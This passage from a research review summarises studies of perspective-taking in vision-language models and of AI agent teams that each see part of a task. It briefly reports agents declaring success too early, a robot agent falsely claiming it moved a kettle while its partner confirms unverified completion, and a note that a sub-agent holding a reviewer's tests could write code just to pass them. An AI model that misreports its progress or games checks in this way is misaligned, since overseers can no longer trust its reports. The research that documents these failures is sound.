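If models fail because they misinterpret the request, a prompt that makes the intended meaning clear should fix the problem. Guo and colleagues added one sentence to explain that the director does not know about blocks they cannot see and so refers only to those they can.

Without the sentence, between 11 and 83% of the GPT models' replies correctly reported the director's view but still chose the hidden block. With it, fewer than 1% did so on any model that received it. The visibility question also no longer made results worse, changing hidden-block choices by at most 3 percentage points on the three GPT models tested both ways.

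Both halves of the added sentence mattered. When the prompt stated only what the director knew, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave a correct report but chose the wrong block in 16% of replies. When the prompt stated only what the director's words referred to, GPT-6 Luna made the same error in 11%. An irrelevant sentence about how a computer program had drawn the picture also lowered GPT-6 Luna's error rate by 13 percentage points, so not every improvement on that model comes from the meaning of the added text.

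The sentence did not make the models reliable. The six GPT models chose the correct block in only 53 to 96% of replies, and in most of the remaining mistakes they chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it. Those replies kept to the director's set of blocks but wrongly applied "largest" to the painted numbers. Several models did no better with the sentence and the visibility question than with neither. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, was right 91% of the time with the plain request and 70% with both additions.

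The sentence barely helped Muse Glimmer, as one would expect if the model misjudges the director's line of sight. GPT-6 Luna also misjudged it in all 63 of its remaining hidden-block choices, each time listing the hidden block as visible to the director.

The added sentence can also be false. A person who put the large block behind the partition a minute ago knows it is there and may well want it. A robot following the sentence would then pick the wrong block. The remedy is suitable only where the designer knows that users cannot refer to objects outside their current view.

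### Why the two studies disagree

Asking first about visibility led to more correct moves in Zhang and colleagues' study but fewer in Guo and colleagues'. The three researchers who worked on both studies do not know why the results differ.

GPT-5.5 took part in both, which helps to locate the disagreement.

| GPT-5.5's correct moves | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Without the visibility question | 0 of 12 | 93% |
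| With the visibility question | 10 of 12 | 80% |

The two studies' results nearly agree when the question comes first. The main puzzle is why the same model, given only the request, was always wrong in one study and nearly always right in the other.

Guo and colleagues point out that the two studies used different scenes, labels and wording. For example, one used letters and colour words, and the other used numbers. Zhang and colleagues report results without step-by-step reasoning, while Guo and colleagues let every model reason at a medium setting. A model that has to answer immediately may not consider the director until a question prompts it to, whereas one that reasons first may do so unprompted, as Qwen did in 751 of 800 replies without the question. The question then adds little information and can still lead the model to misinterpret the request.

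Qwen's two kinds of mistake could explain this. Asking a model to reason helps if most of its wrong choices come from overlooking what the director sees, but does harm if it causes more misreadings than it prevents. This explanation is untested because neither study compared reasoning with no reasoning on the same scenes and prompts.

In either case, a correct report followed by a wrong choice does not show that a model is unable to use another person's view. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block in 92% of replies when it was asked for the report first, but in 4% when it was given the request alone. A test that always asked for the report first would therefore make the model seem incapable of the task.

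### Describing an object to someone elsewhere in the room

Models can also give the descriptions, and partners can see the same objects from different places. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) built an early test of both in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*. They placed a speaker and a listener in 3D scans of real rooms and added three balls that both could see. The speaker saw the target ball in blue and the other two in red, but the listener saw all three in red, so the speaker had to describe where the target was.

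Across 1,485 scenes, human listeners found the right ball 87.6% of the time when a person described it, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Their success rate fell to 64.9% with descriptions by GPT-4o and 55.7% with descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Ferret, the best model listener, found the right ball 69.2% of the time from human descriptions. All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

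People often described the ball's position relative to themselves or the listener, as in "on your left" or "closest to me". Models mostly described its position relative to other things in the room and seldom mentioned the listener. They also wrote far more, but extra detail does not help a listener if it describes the scene only from the speaker's view. In one comparison, GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 79 tokens (words or parts of words) and people's averaged 16, yet people's worked much better.

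Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on the choices that human listeners made after reading 200 of its descriptions. If a listener picked the wrong ball, the training treated the description as a better fit for that ball than for the target. The success rate rose from 58.9% to 69.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 67.1% on the same scenes. The descriptions shrank from 61 tokens to 16, about the human average, although this training used no human descriptions. In a sample, the share that mentioned the listener's position rose from 3% to 21%, so the model had apparently learned from misunderstandings to describe scenes more as people would.

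### How the scene looks from the other side

The partition tests require only level-1 perspective-taking, which is working out what the partner can see. If the partners face each other, interpreting "the cup on the left" requires level 2, which is working out how the scene looks from the partner's position. Guo and colleagues note that when a prompt does not specify a viewpoint, vision-language models mostly answer from the camera's viewpoint.

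Stating the viewpoint explicitly helps only some models. In the grids of Prunty and colleagues, the director sometimes asked for the leftmost or rightmost object "from my point of view", which meant the opposite end for the model. When no hidden object competed with the target, o3 got 97% of these right, but o4-mini got only 19%, compared with 95% when the phrase was "from your point of view". GPT-4o mini got fewer than 1% right, far below chance, because it consistently picked from the wrong end.

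Swapping left and right works only when the partners face opposite ways. To test whether the models could do more than this, Prunty and colleagues showed them rooms from above, with a person facing in any direction and a character such as a 6 on the floor. The models had to say which character the person saw.

| Difference between the two viewpoints | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
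| 0–45° | 60% | 45% | 31% | 82% |
| 45–90° | 37% | 28% | 28% | 51% |
| 90–135° | 33% | 32% | 34% | 21% |
| 135–180° | 72% | 57% | 54% | 7% |

GPT-4o mini mostly reported what it saw itself, so it did well only when the viewpoints were similar. The two reasoning models did best when the viewpoints were similar or nearly opposite and worst in between. Prunty and colleagues conclude that these models relied on shortcuts, such as "a 6 becomes a 9 from the other side", instead of rotating the scene. A partner around the corner of a table would therefore have been harder for these models than one directly across it. Some of the errors, however, occurred because the models often misjudged which way the person was facing, even though an arrow in the picture showed it.

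*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models, mostly older open ones, on a similar task called FlipSet. A photograph shows a toy monkey on the far side of a card with characters such as "81". The model must choose from four options what the monkey sees, which in this example is "18". On average, the models chose the intended answer 9.0% of the time and repeated what the camera saw 75.9% of the time.

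The pattern is surprising given how 24 of the models answered simpler questions about the same pictures. They recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. When they had to rotate the characters without considering the monkey, they were right 26.1% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about the monkey's view, a model that knew the views differed could score about 33% by ruling out the camera's version and guessing among the other three options, but these models scored only 10.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could not combine knowing that the views differ with rotating the characters.

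FlipSet's answer key is questionable. As Wang and colleagues describe the photographs, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would then see blank paper or, if the print showed through, a mirror image, so a "d" would look like a "b". The key counts only "p" as correct because it rotates the characters 180 degrees, which is how they would look to someone across a table if the card lay flat. Some of the supposedly egocentric answers may therefore come from a badly posed question. The test of rotation alone does not depend on where the monkey sits, so its poor scores are easier to trust.

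Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, try to make the rotation unnecessary by training two small Qwen3.5 models to mark the other viewpoint on the picture. When asked what is to the left of a person in a photograph, the model first locates the person and predicts four points: an origin and the ends of three arrows for the person's front, left and up. A simple program draws the arrows on the image, and the model answers from the marked picture, where it can read off the direction of "left" instead of imagining it. The training also included questions that need no change of viewpoint, so that the model would learn when to skip the drawing.

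The trained models did better than the originals on tests of perspective-taking. Accuracy fell when Xiao and colleagues altered the arrows, which suggests that the models used them. The method needs a reference object with a recognisable front, as people do when they give each other intrinsic directions. It also assumes that the question makes clear whose viewpoint to use. If a person across the table says only "the left cup", the model still has to decide whose left to draw.

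## Trials of AI agent teams that each see part of the task

Unlike the models in the director task, agents that work as a team can exchange messages, so in principle they can tell each other what they are missing. In several 2026 trials, researchers gave each agent only part of a problem and let the agents talk. The teams often failed, but the split views weren't necessarily the cause, because an agent can misread an image or plan badly even with all the facts. The clearest way to separate these causes is a *full-information control*, in which a single agent gets the whole problem.

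### What splitting a problem costs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, ran such a control with 11 models on 32 puzzles. One copy of a model received the whole puzzle, or two copies each received a part and exchanged messages. Neither part was enough to solve the puzzle. The "tax" is the difference between the two average scores:

tax = score of one copy with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with a part each

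Each average covers 50 attempts. The single copy could revise its answer once, because partners who talk get several chances to reconsider.

When working in pairs, every model lost the largest share of its solo score on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on questions about how things are related, and least on puzzles with constraints, such as seating plans. The weakest models lost about half of their solo scores. Stronger models lost less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. The puzzles were in text, so poor vision cannot explain the losses.

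### The street map with swapped coordinates

Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed a task in which they had to find a route from (0,0) to (6,6) on a seven-by-seven street map, even though one had the facts that the other lacked. The "street agent" saw open cells and one-way streets, while the "wall agent" also saw walls.

The wall agent soon wrote out a "combined map", although the street agent had not yet described anything that could go on one. In doing so, it swapped the rows and columns of its own walls:

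| Where the wall was | Where the wall agent put it |
|---|---|
| (3,1) | (1,3) |
| (2,4) | (4,2) |
| (2,5) | (5,2) |
| (3,6) | (6,3) |
| (4,6) | (6,4) |
| (6,0) | (0,6) |

It also listed walls at (1,1) and (3,3), which stay the same when the two numbers are swapped. The start and the goal also stay the same, so the partners could agree on both without noticing the swap.

The street agent corrected some coordinates in its next message but did not question the walls. It then checked the proposed route step by step against the false list, and the pair agreed on a route around walls that did not exist.

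The original mistake was misreading a text grid, which an agent working alone could also do. Splitting the task made the mistake harder to catch because the agent that checked the route could not see any walls. The mistake resembles a disagreement over whose "left" to use, since both partners can use the same numbers for different places. The scoring program accepted routes in any of sixteen coordinate schemes, so swapping the two coordinates consistently would have done no harm. The partners could have discovered the swap by comparing coordinates for something they both saw off the grid's diagonal.

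Sun and colleagues looked for four steps in each conversation:

- The agents claim only what one of them can support from its own part.
- At least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- They write down the combined facts before they settle on an answer.
- The agent that receives the answer works it out again.

In 67% of failed conversations, at least two of these steps were missing. In another 13%, all four were present, so the list is incomplete.

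Adding four instructions to the models' prompts, one for each step, closed 38% of the gap between pairs and single agents, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Without the instruction to work out the answer again, the other three closed only about 10%. On spatial puzzles, those three closed 2%, compared with 27% for all four. Rechecking therefore seems valuable, but it was not enough for the street map. The street agent rechecked the route, but it could not have found the error without asking for the wall agent's original grid.

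### Four puzzles for pairs of GPT-4o

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, 100 on each of four tasks. The agents looked at screenshots, exchanged text and had up to 30 turns. In a second experiment of 200 conversations, both agents received extra instructions on how to collaborate.

| Task | What the partners see | Success | With extra instructions |
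|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract figures | One sees four figures in order, and the other must reproduce the sequence | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the obstacles and the destination, and the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the same grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Two scenes | Each sees a version of a picture with two objects missing | 80% | 88% |
| All tasks | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

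In the grid task, both agents saw the same grid and still failed 27% of the time, so different views cannot account for every failure in these trials. The grid task is a different puzzle from the other three, though, so it is not a full-information control for them.

GPT-4o also read the conversations and listed 1,621 problems, which a clustering program sorted into six types:

| Type of problem | Share of all problems |
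|---|---|
| Failing to verify progress, or declaring success too early | 34.7% |
| Ignoring feedback | 21.2% |
| Vague, wordy or repetitive descriptions | 17.4% |
| Losing track of what the pair has tried | 15.1% |
| Misjudging directions or layout | 6.0% |
| Misreading an image | 5.6% |

Nearly all the misread images (97%) came from the grid task, so they were unrelated to different views. Ignoring feedback is mostly a planning problem. In one conversation about abstract figures, an agent learned that two figures in its sequence were wrong, tried another sequence, then submitted the first one again. Of these errors, vague descriptions are the most like ambiguous instructions between partners. In the task with two scenes, for example, one agent told the other to look for "some items near the towel".

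Agents ignored feedback in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. Hernandez and Wilson treat this as the strongest sign of failure, but conversation length explains some of the difference. Failed conversations ran for all 30 turns, while successful ones took 11 on average, so failing pairs had many more chances to ignore feedback.

Under the extra instructions, agents were to treat a first interpretation as a guess, describe objects by several features, ask specific questions, never resubmit a rejected answer, and change strategy after two failures. The overall gain of 10 percentage points is statistically significant, but the gains on individual tasks are not. Success also rose on the grid task, where the agents had the same view, so the instructions may have made them more careful in general without helping them allow for a partner's view.

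GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The human success rates that Hernandez and Wilson list for comparison, such as 78 to 96% for abstract figures, come from different tasks with different rules, so they do not show how far the model falls short of people on these puzzles.

### A guide who can see the line

The CollabSim study by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tests the effect of missing information more directly. It adapts the Map Task, with one agent as the guide and another as the follower, who draws the route. The guide received the follower's messages in both conditions but could see the line on the follower's map in only one.

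| Model | Route accuracy, line not visible to guide | Route accuracy, line visible to guide | Reported confidence, not visible / visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| Llama-4 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.95 / 0.99 |

With GPT-5.5, the guide got the follower to draw the route almost perfectly when it could see the follower's line. The guide could evidently plan and describe a route, but had lacked information about what the follower had drawn. The follower never erased anything when the guide could not see the line, but corrections made up 36% of its drawing actions when the guide could.

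Missing information cannot fully explain the other models' results, because Llama-4 remained poor with the line in view and Qwen3.6 got worse. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. One passage in their paper swaps the two conditions, but the detailed set-up and the discussion of the results agree with the table.

The agents' reported confidence was almost useless for predicting failure. Llama-4 pairs reported a confidence of 0.95 but drew routes with an accuracy of 0.05. Telling such a pair to ask when unsure would help little.

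Studies of people also suggest that seeing a partner's work helps. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments in which pairs had a reduced view of a shared workspace. To compensate, people described things in more detail and asked for clarification more often, and they took longer. A view of the work area often helped more than a view of the partner's face.

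### Three directors who each see one wall

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) adapted the Lego task with three directors and one builder for AI agents. Each director received a text description of one wall of a structure up to three layers high on a nine-cell grid. The builder saw the current board and the directors' latest messages, and could place or remove one block per turn.

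The same block can look different from different walls. A long block covers two cells, so it looks like size 2 to a director facing its long side and size 1 to one facing its end. One director may then ask for a large blue block in a corner and another for a small one there, although both mean the same block. Unless someone works this out, the builder may conclude that the directors disagree.

Nath and colleagues tested fifteen models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. After 20 turns, they scored how closely the board matched the target on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade each director's private reasoning and public messages.

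| Average for each group | Seven commercial "frontier" models | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of spatial reasoning | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Quality of individual messages | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Progress towards the target | 0.387 | 0.525 |

The frontier models wrote better individual messages but built less. A good message from one director may repeat or conflict with what another has said. For example, two directors might each describe the same corner block precisely but omit its layer, leaving the builder without enough information to place it.

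Nath and colleagues therefore also graded whether all the messages in a turn were enough, when combined, to identify a correct move. This combined grade was much lower on turns when the builder failed to make a recommended move, while the grades for individual messages were nearly the same whether the builder succeeded or not. However, GPT-4o-mini was both the builder and the grader. It may have had trouble interpreting the same messages in both roles, which would make the link between the combined grade and the builder's success look stronger than it is.

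Weaker teams also asked for too many removals. About 95% of the useful moves were placements, but some directors called for removals early, before the board had many errors. Each director could object to a different block, and every removal used a turn. Across the 15 models, excess removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress. Directors who made more use of what only they could see tended to ask for more removals, which may be why better individual messages were associated with worse results.

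These averages do not show that stronger models make worse partners. The best team, which used the frontier model Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.675, and the frontier group also included small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini.

The trial had no control in which a single director saw all three walls. Such a director might also have struggled, since the most common errors were about which layer a block belonged to, which is a problem of spatial reasoning. The builder had unusual help, because it chose from up to five moves that a program had already checked against the target.

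### Talking about things that nobody has seen

Teams of agents can do worse when they talk than when they don't. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) added a chat channel to the household robot benchmark PARTNR. A simulated robot and a simulated humanoid started in different rooms, and each kept its own record of what it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects.

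The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A conflict occurs when both agents choose the same action on the same object.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Decisions in conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| A message takes the place of an action | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

When the agents could talk to each other, they almost stopped duplicating work, but they completed fewer tasks. Duplicating work wastes time but may still get the job done, whereas two agents that talk can agree to stop too early or skip a step. The resources used by messaging don't explain the decline, because the agents did even worse when messages used none.

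Neither agent had observed about two-thirds of the objects and places they mentioned. Not all of these mentions were false. An agent may name a lamp from the task while planning to move it, before anyone has found it. Such a mention can mislead a partner who treats it as a report of something seen. In the condition where messages replaced actions, only 12% of mentions concerned something that the sender had seen and the receiver had not.

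In one task, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put all three on a chair in the dining room. The robot said at the first step that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid said it could not find a kettle, but then confirmed that this part was complete. When the robot admitted that it did not know where the kettle was, the humanoid replied that they had already moved it. They failed to find the lamp, skipped it and the backpack, and reported putting the kettle on a chair. The agents achieved none of the task's goals, compared with 83% when they worked without messages.

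Listeners in the director task often rely too much on their own view. The humanoid made the opposite mistake by accepting its partner's claim even though it had searched for the kettle itself.

Messages did help when they contained accurate information. In another task, the robot put a toy pineapple on a kitchen counter, then told the humanoid which counter so that it could put the toy food beside the pineapple. The pair achieved all the goals with messages, compared with a third of them without.

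Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found that all three models they tested succeeded less often with messages than without, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Mistral Large's success rate fell by 5 percentage points, a net loss of about four tasks in 80, which could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unrounded success rate without messages, 0.706, is also puzzling because no whole number of successes in 80 tasks gives that rate. All the reported rates would fit 51 tasks, so the sample may be smaller than the paper states.

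The trial compared talking with silence, so it shows how much talking helped or hurt, but not how well the agents would have done with a complete record of the house.

### Instructions for an agent that lacks the context

Partners can also have different views when there is no physical scene. In many AI systems, a coordinating agent divides up a job and writes instructions for other agents, called *sub-agents*. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for personal AI agents in which each sub-agent works from a written prompt in its own context. The coordinator gets back only the result, which keeps its context from filling up with details. This separation also means that neither agent sees everything the other has read.

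A coordinator that has looked at three log files might tell a sub-agent to "start with the largest one". If the sub-agent can access only two of them, it may open the wrong file without noticing. The coordinator is like a speaker who can see a block that the listener cannot.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write such instructions. Each of its 110 scenarios described two to six roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, and supplied 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model had to give each role everything it needed and nothing else. In one version of the test, the model listed the pieces for each role, and in the other it wrote the prompts themselves.

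The 33 models passed an average of 17.2% of the tests, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. A model fails a test if it puts even one piece in the wrong place. With five roles and ten pieces, it makes 50 decisions, so a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will pass only about 61% of the tests. A model can therefore have a low pass rate even if most of its instructions are sensible, although a single omission may be enough to mislead a sub-agent.

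The models made several kinds of mistake:

- **Missing background.** Depending on the scenario, models left out shared background for 12 to 39% of the roles that did the work and 17 to 45% of those that reviewed it.
- **Information for the wrong role.** When they listed the pieces, models gave out about 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario. A programmer who receives the reviewer's private tests, for example, can write code just to pass them.
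- **Confused handovers.** Some prompts told the planning agents to write the file that belonged to the programming agents.
- **Unreachable instructions.** Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that same file, where the sub-agent would find it only after opening the file.

The coordinator's difficulty was working out what someone else would need. It had every piece of information in front of it, and vision played no part in the errors. The best models from eight of the other nine companies did worse when writing the prompts than when listing the pieces. Similarly, some models could report what a director saw but then chose the hidden block. Part of the drop in scores may come from the scoring program, which looks for distinctive phrases and can penalise a good paraphrase.

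Sun and colleagues did not run the sub-agents, so the trial doesn't show how often a faulty prompt would spoil the work. A capable sub-agent might find the missing background or ask for it. But the scenarios draw on the researchers' own engineering work and on patterns from systems in use, and they report that engineers still have to inspect and repair the prompts that models write.

### People paired with models

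Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people and GPT-5.2 in every combination. As in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram experiment, a director described objects so that a matcher could arrange them in the same order. The objects were 12 baskets without obvious names, and each pair repeated the task four times, in a new order each time.

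The partners' views differed mainly in the order of the baskets. Both saw the same 12, which included most of what they needed, but the matcher also saw four that its partner could not.

| Director and matcher | Number of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Person directing GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of all in the first round, with no clear improvement |
| GPT-5.2 directing a person | 17 | Started at 85%, then fell by about 15 points per round |
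| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |

Human pairs settled on short names and used fewer words each time. GPT-5.2 directors wrote long descriptions and sometimes added new details to ones that had already worked. In later rounds, they also began to describe baskets in the wrong order, a failure to keep track of the task that can be explained without any difference in views. Some human matchers asked for clarification at first, then seemed to give up.

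Two copies of GPT-5.2 reused much of their earlier wording without becoming briefer or more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues caution that models can repeat a partner's words without establishing common ground. A matcher that repeats a whole description has received the words but may still place the wrong basket.

The fall in accuracy may also depend on how the model was set up. In the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues set GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning to "none" so it would reply quickly, although their prompt still led it to reason step by step before each message or move. In follow-up trials with built-in reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies scored between 83 and 100% in every round, with no steady decline. These trials had at most two pairs per setting and none included a person, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would make GPT-5.2 a better partner for people.

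## Experiments on asking, checking and adapting to the partner

When Hernandez and Wilson gave pairs of GPT-4o agents instructions on how to collaborate, their success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but the instructions changed several behaviors at once. Other experiments test such changes separately. They let agents only tell or only ask, add a program that checks each move, or train a speaker for one kind of listener. The hardest case for most of these remedies is a listener who hears "the largest block", sees one block that fits and so has no reason to ask.

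### Telling and asking

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two agents sorted objects into four bins on a table. Rules such as "these two objects go in the same bin" determined where everything belonged, and each agent knew only some of the rules. On each turn, an agent could move an object or, in three of the four conditions, send a message. Agents in the telling condition could volunteer a rule but not ask for one. Agents in the asking condition could ask about an object, but could share a rule only in reply. In the third condition agents could do both, and in the fourth they could not communicate.

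Peng and colleagues trained small open models on sample games for each condition and tested them on 300 new games. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of Llama 3.1-8B, first without and then with a *verifier*, a program that screens the agents' moves.

| Agents can | With written reasoning | Without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tell and ask | 59% / 89% | 27% / 53% |
| Ask only | 57% / 83% | 34% / 52% |
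| Tell only | 37% / 65% | 26% / 40% |
| Neither | 38% / 54% | 85% / 94% |

Without the verifier, all three open models did better by asking than by telling, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. Unless its partner asks, an agent has to guess which rules the partner lacks. When Llama 3.1-8B could only tell, 79% of the rules it shared repeated something one of the agents had already shared, compared with fewer than 1% when it could only ask and reply.

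Letting agents volunteer rules as well as ask for them raised the success rate of Llama 3.1-8B with written reasoning by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered Llama 3-8B's from 52% to 30%. With the verifier, agents that could volunteer rules took 52% more moves than the best solution a planning program found, while those that could only ask took 25% more. AI agents also wrote longer messages than people in the reference games in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), using about 59 tokens per turn in successful rounds, compared with 7 for people.

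Agents that never communicated got the highest scores in the table. The game rejected any wrong placement, so a silent agent could try one bin after another until the game accepted the object. This approach would be useless or harmful for a robot that has to throw out one of several boxes.

Thirty people then played with the trained agents. They succeeded in 92% of games with an agent that could share information and ask questions, and in 91% with a silent one. The games took almost the same number of steps. But the silent agent attempted nearly twice as many wrong placements per game (3.6 against 1.9), and people found it more confusing. They sent it about three messages per game, although it never replied.

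Partners also need compatible ways of communicating. When one agent could only tell and the other could only ask and reply, the pair succeeded in 41% of games with the verifier. The first agent never asked, so the second had no chance to share its rules.

### What the verifier contributes

At each step, the verifier checked up to four actions proposed by the model and accepted the first valid one. It rejected moves that were physically impossible, messages that repeated known facts, and placements that contradicted the rules the agent knew. It also worked out what those rules implied. For example, if A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, then A and C do too.

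This last ability accounts for most of the improvement. For Llama 3.1-8B agents that could tell and ask, a simpler verifier that checked only physical possibility raised success from 59% to 66%, one that checked only messages raised it to 65%, and the full verifier raised it to 89%. The full verifier mainly helped agents reason about the facts they had, since it also helped agents that had no messages to check. Llama 3-8B with written reasoning gained 40 points from the verifier both when it could tell and ask and when it could do neither.

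The full verifier takes more computation because the model must propose several actions, but it reduced the number of actions taken by 27% for Llama 3.1-8B agents that could both share and request information. The method needs a program that can work out the consequences of the rules in each new task, and it assumes that the agent can try an invalid action without lasting harm.

Such a verifier would let a listener move the wrong block. The listener can reach the 8 cm block, and it is the largest one she sees, so the move passes every check unless the program also has a record of what the speaker sees. Peng and colleagues did not test this kind of ambiguity, because their rules used relations such as "same bin" and "same row", which hold from either side of the table. Their agents lacked information but did not have to work out whose view a word depended on.

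### When asking first saves words

A more controlled test in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows how much a question can shorten an exchange. One agent held a table of yes-or-no decisions for a set of error codes, and another knew which code mattered. If the table holder has to send a message without knowing the code, it must describe the whole table, which takes about *K* bits for *K* codes. If the other agent first names the code, the exchange takes only log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, plus one bit for the reply. For 64 codes, that is 7 bits instead of about 64.

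With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code asked first, and 74 when the agent with the table sent what it could without being asked. Asking first made no difference when both agents already knew the code, or when a program compressed a table of up to 64 entries enough to fit the limit. A question is therefore useful when the sender does not know what the receiver needs and cannot easily send everything.

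The models also had to use the opportunity. Gemma-4-E4B was supposed to supply the code but left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the table holder sent entries without a question.

Chu and Shen also show why partners should exchange details instead of degrees of confidence. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They can't find out whether the connectors match by sharing those numbers, but they can by naming the connectors. Similarly, a speaker and a listener who have different blocks in mind can truthfully tell each other that they are certain without discovering the mismatch.

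In the error-code task, the agent that asks knows exactly what information it lacks, but a listener who hears an ambiguous instruction may not. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) says it is an open question whether language models turn uncertainty into requests for clarification. Even a model that did so reliably would never ask if it was certain it had understood the instruction.

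### A follower who sees two metres ahead

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, studied question-asking in simulated rooms. A leader knew the exact position of every object and had to guide a follower to a target such as an apple. The follower saw only objects within two metres and a 90-degree field of view. If an instruction mentioned a landmark the follower could not see, the follower was supposed to ask about it.

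| Agent | Reached the target in 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Alone, with full sight | 16% |
| Alone, with the follower's limited sight | 11% |
| Leader | 35% |
| Follower guided by the leader | 17% |

Baek and colleagues attribute the gap between the leader and the guided follower to poor communication. In one logged episode, the leader said the apple was "directly to your left" and told the follower to move left. The leader had worked out "left" from its own orientation, and the follower walked into a wall. In another, the follower could see a cabinet on its left but still moved left when told to and hit it. The leader repeated the instruction, and the follower hit the cabinet again.

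Asking a question helped in one episode. The leader said the apple was on the dining table and told the follower to move forward. The follower saw a wall and a sofa but no table, so it asked where the table was in relation to the sofa. The leader then told it to turn right 90 degrees, and the table came into view.

A missing landmark can reveal a misunderstanding, because a follower who can't see a dining table has a reason to ask where it is. But "move left" always seems to make sense, because every follower has a left side. In these episodes, the followers who hit the wall and the cabinet could have noticed that their path was blocked. They would have had no such clue if they had been told to move left across an open floor.

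Followers asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while the number of instructions hardly differed (24 and 26). Baek and colleagues conclude that questions caused the success, but they did not assign some followers to ask and others to stay silent, so their figures do not establish this. Followers may have asked more in rooms that were easier to describe, for example because there were more landmarks to ask about. Baek and colleagues also describe a version with instructions only but report no success rate for it.

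The benefit of having a leader is also uncertain, because it amounts to six tasks in 100 and results varied between runs. When Baek and colleagues reran failed tasks with twice as many steps allowed, the agent with limited sight solved seven of them, but six took fewer steps than the original limit of 30. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model also played both roles in the same conversation, and only an instruction in its prompt kept the follower from using what the leader knew.

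### Detecting a misunderstanding from one map or two

If a listener misunderstands an instruction but has no doubts, someone or something else has to correct the mistake. A designer can state in advance whose view counts, as Guo and colleagues did by adding a sentence about the director, but the statement has to be true. A program could also monitor the conversation and warn the partners when they seem to mean different things.

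Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on 200 referring expressions from the Map Task. Half referred to landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map, and the follower had either chosen the wrong one or not settled on either. The other half referred to landmarks that were the same on both maps, and the partners had understood each other. Three models, including GPT-5, judged each expression with different information. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.90 and 0.96 when they were given only the giver's map and about 0.25 to 0.43 when they were given both.

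Zhu and colleagues conclude that the right perspective matters more than having all the information, but the models answered different questions in the two conditions. With both maps, they had to decide whether the partners meant the same landmark, and with the giver's map, whether the expression was ambiguous on that map. The correct answer to the second question was "yes" whenever the landmark appeared twice, so a program could get all 200 right by counting landmarks, without reading the conversation.

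The correct answers also differed between the conditions in 57 of the 100 difficult cases, where the follower had not settled on a landmark. These cases counted as ambiguous in the giver's condition but not as misunderstandings in the two-map condition. A model given both maps was marked wrong if it replied that the partners did not mean the same landmark, although this is a reasonable description of a follower who has no landmark in mind.

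For a fairer comparison, a second experiment had a model interpret each expression twice, once with only the giver's map and once with only the follower's. The program flagged a misunderstanding if the two interpretations pointed to different landmarks. The partners repaired 13 of the 43 real misunderstandings in the sample within their next five references to landmarks.

| Model | Repairs preceded by a flag, both maps together | Repairs preceded by a flag, separate readings |
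|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 5 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| GPT-5 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

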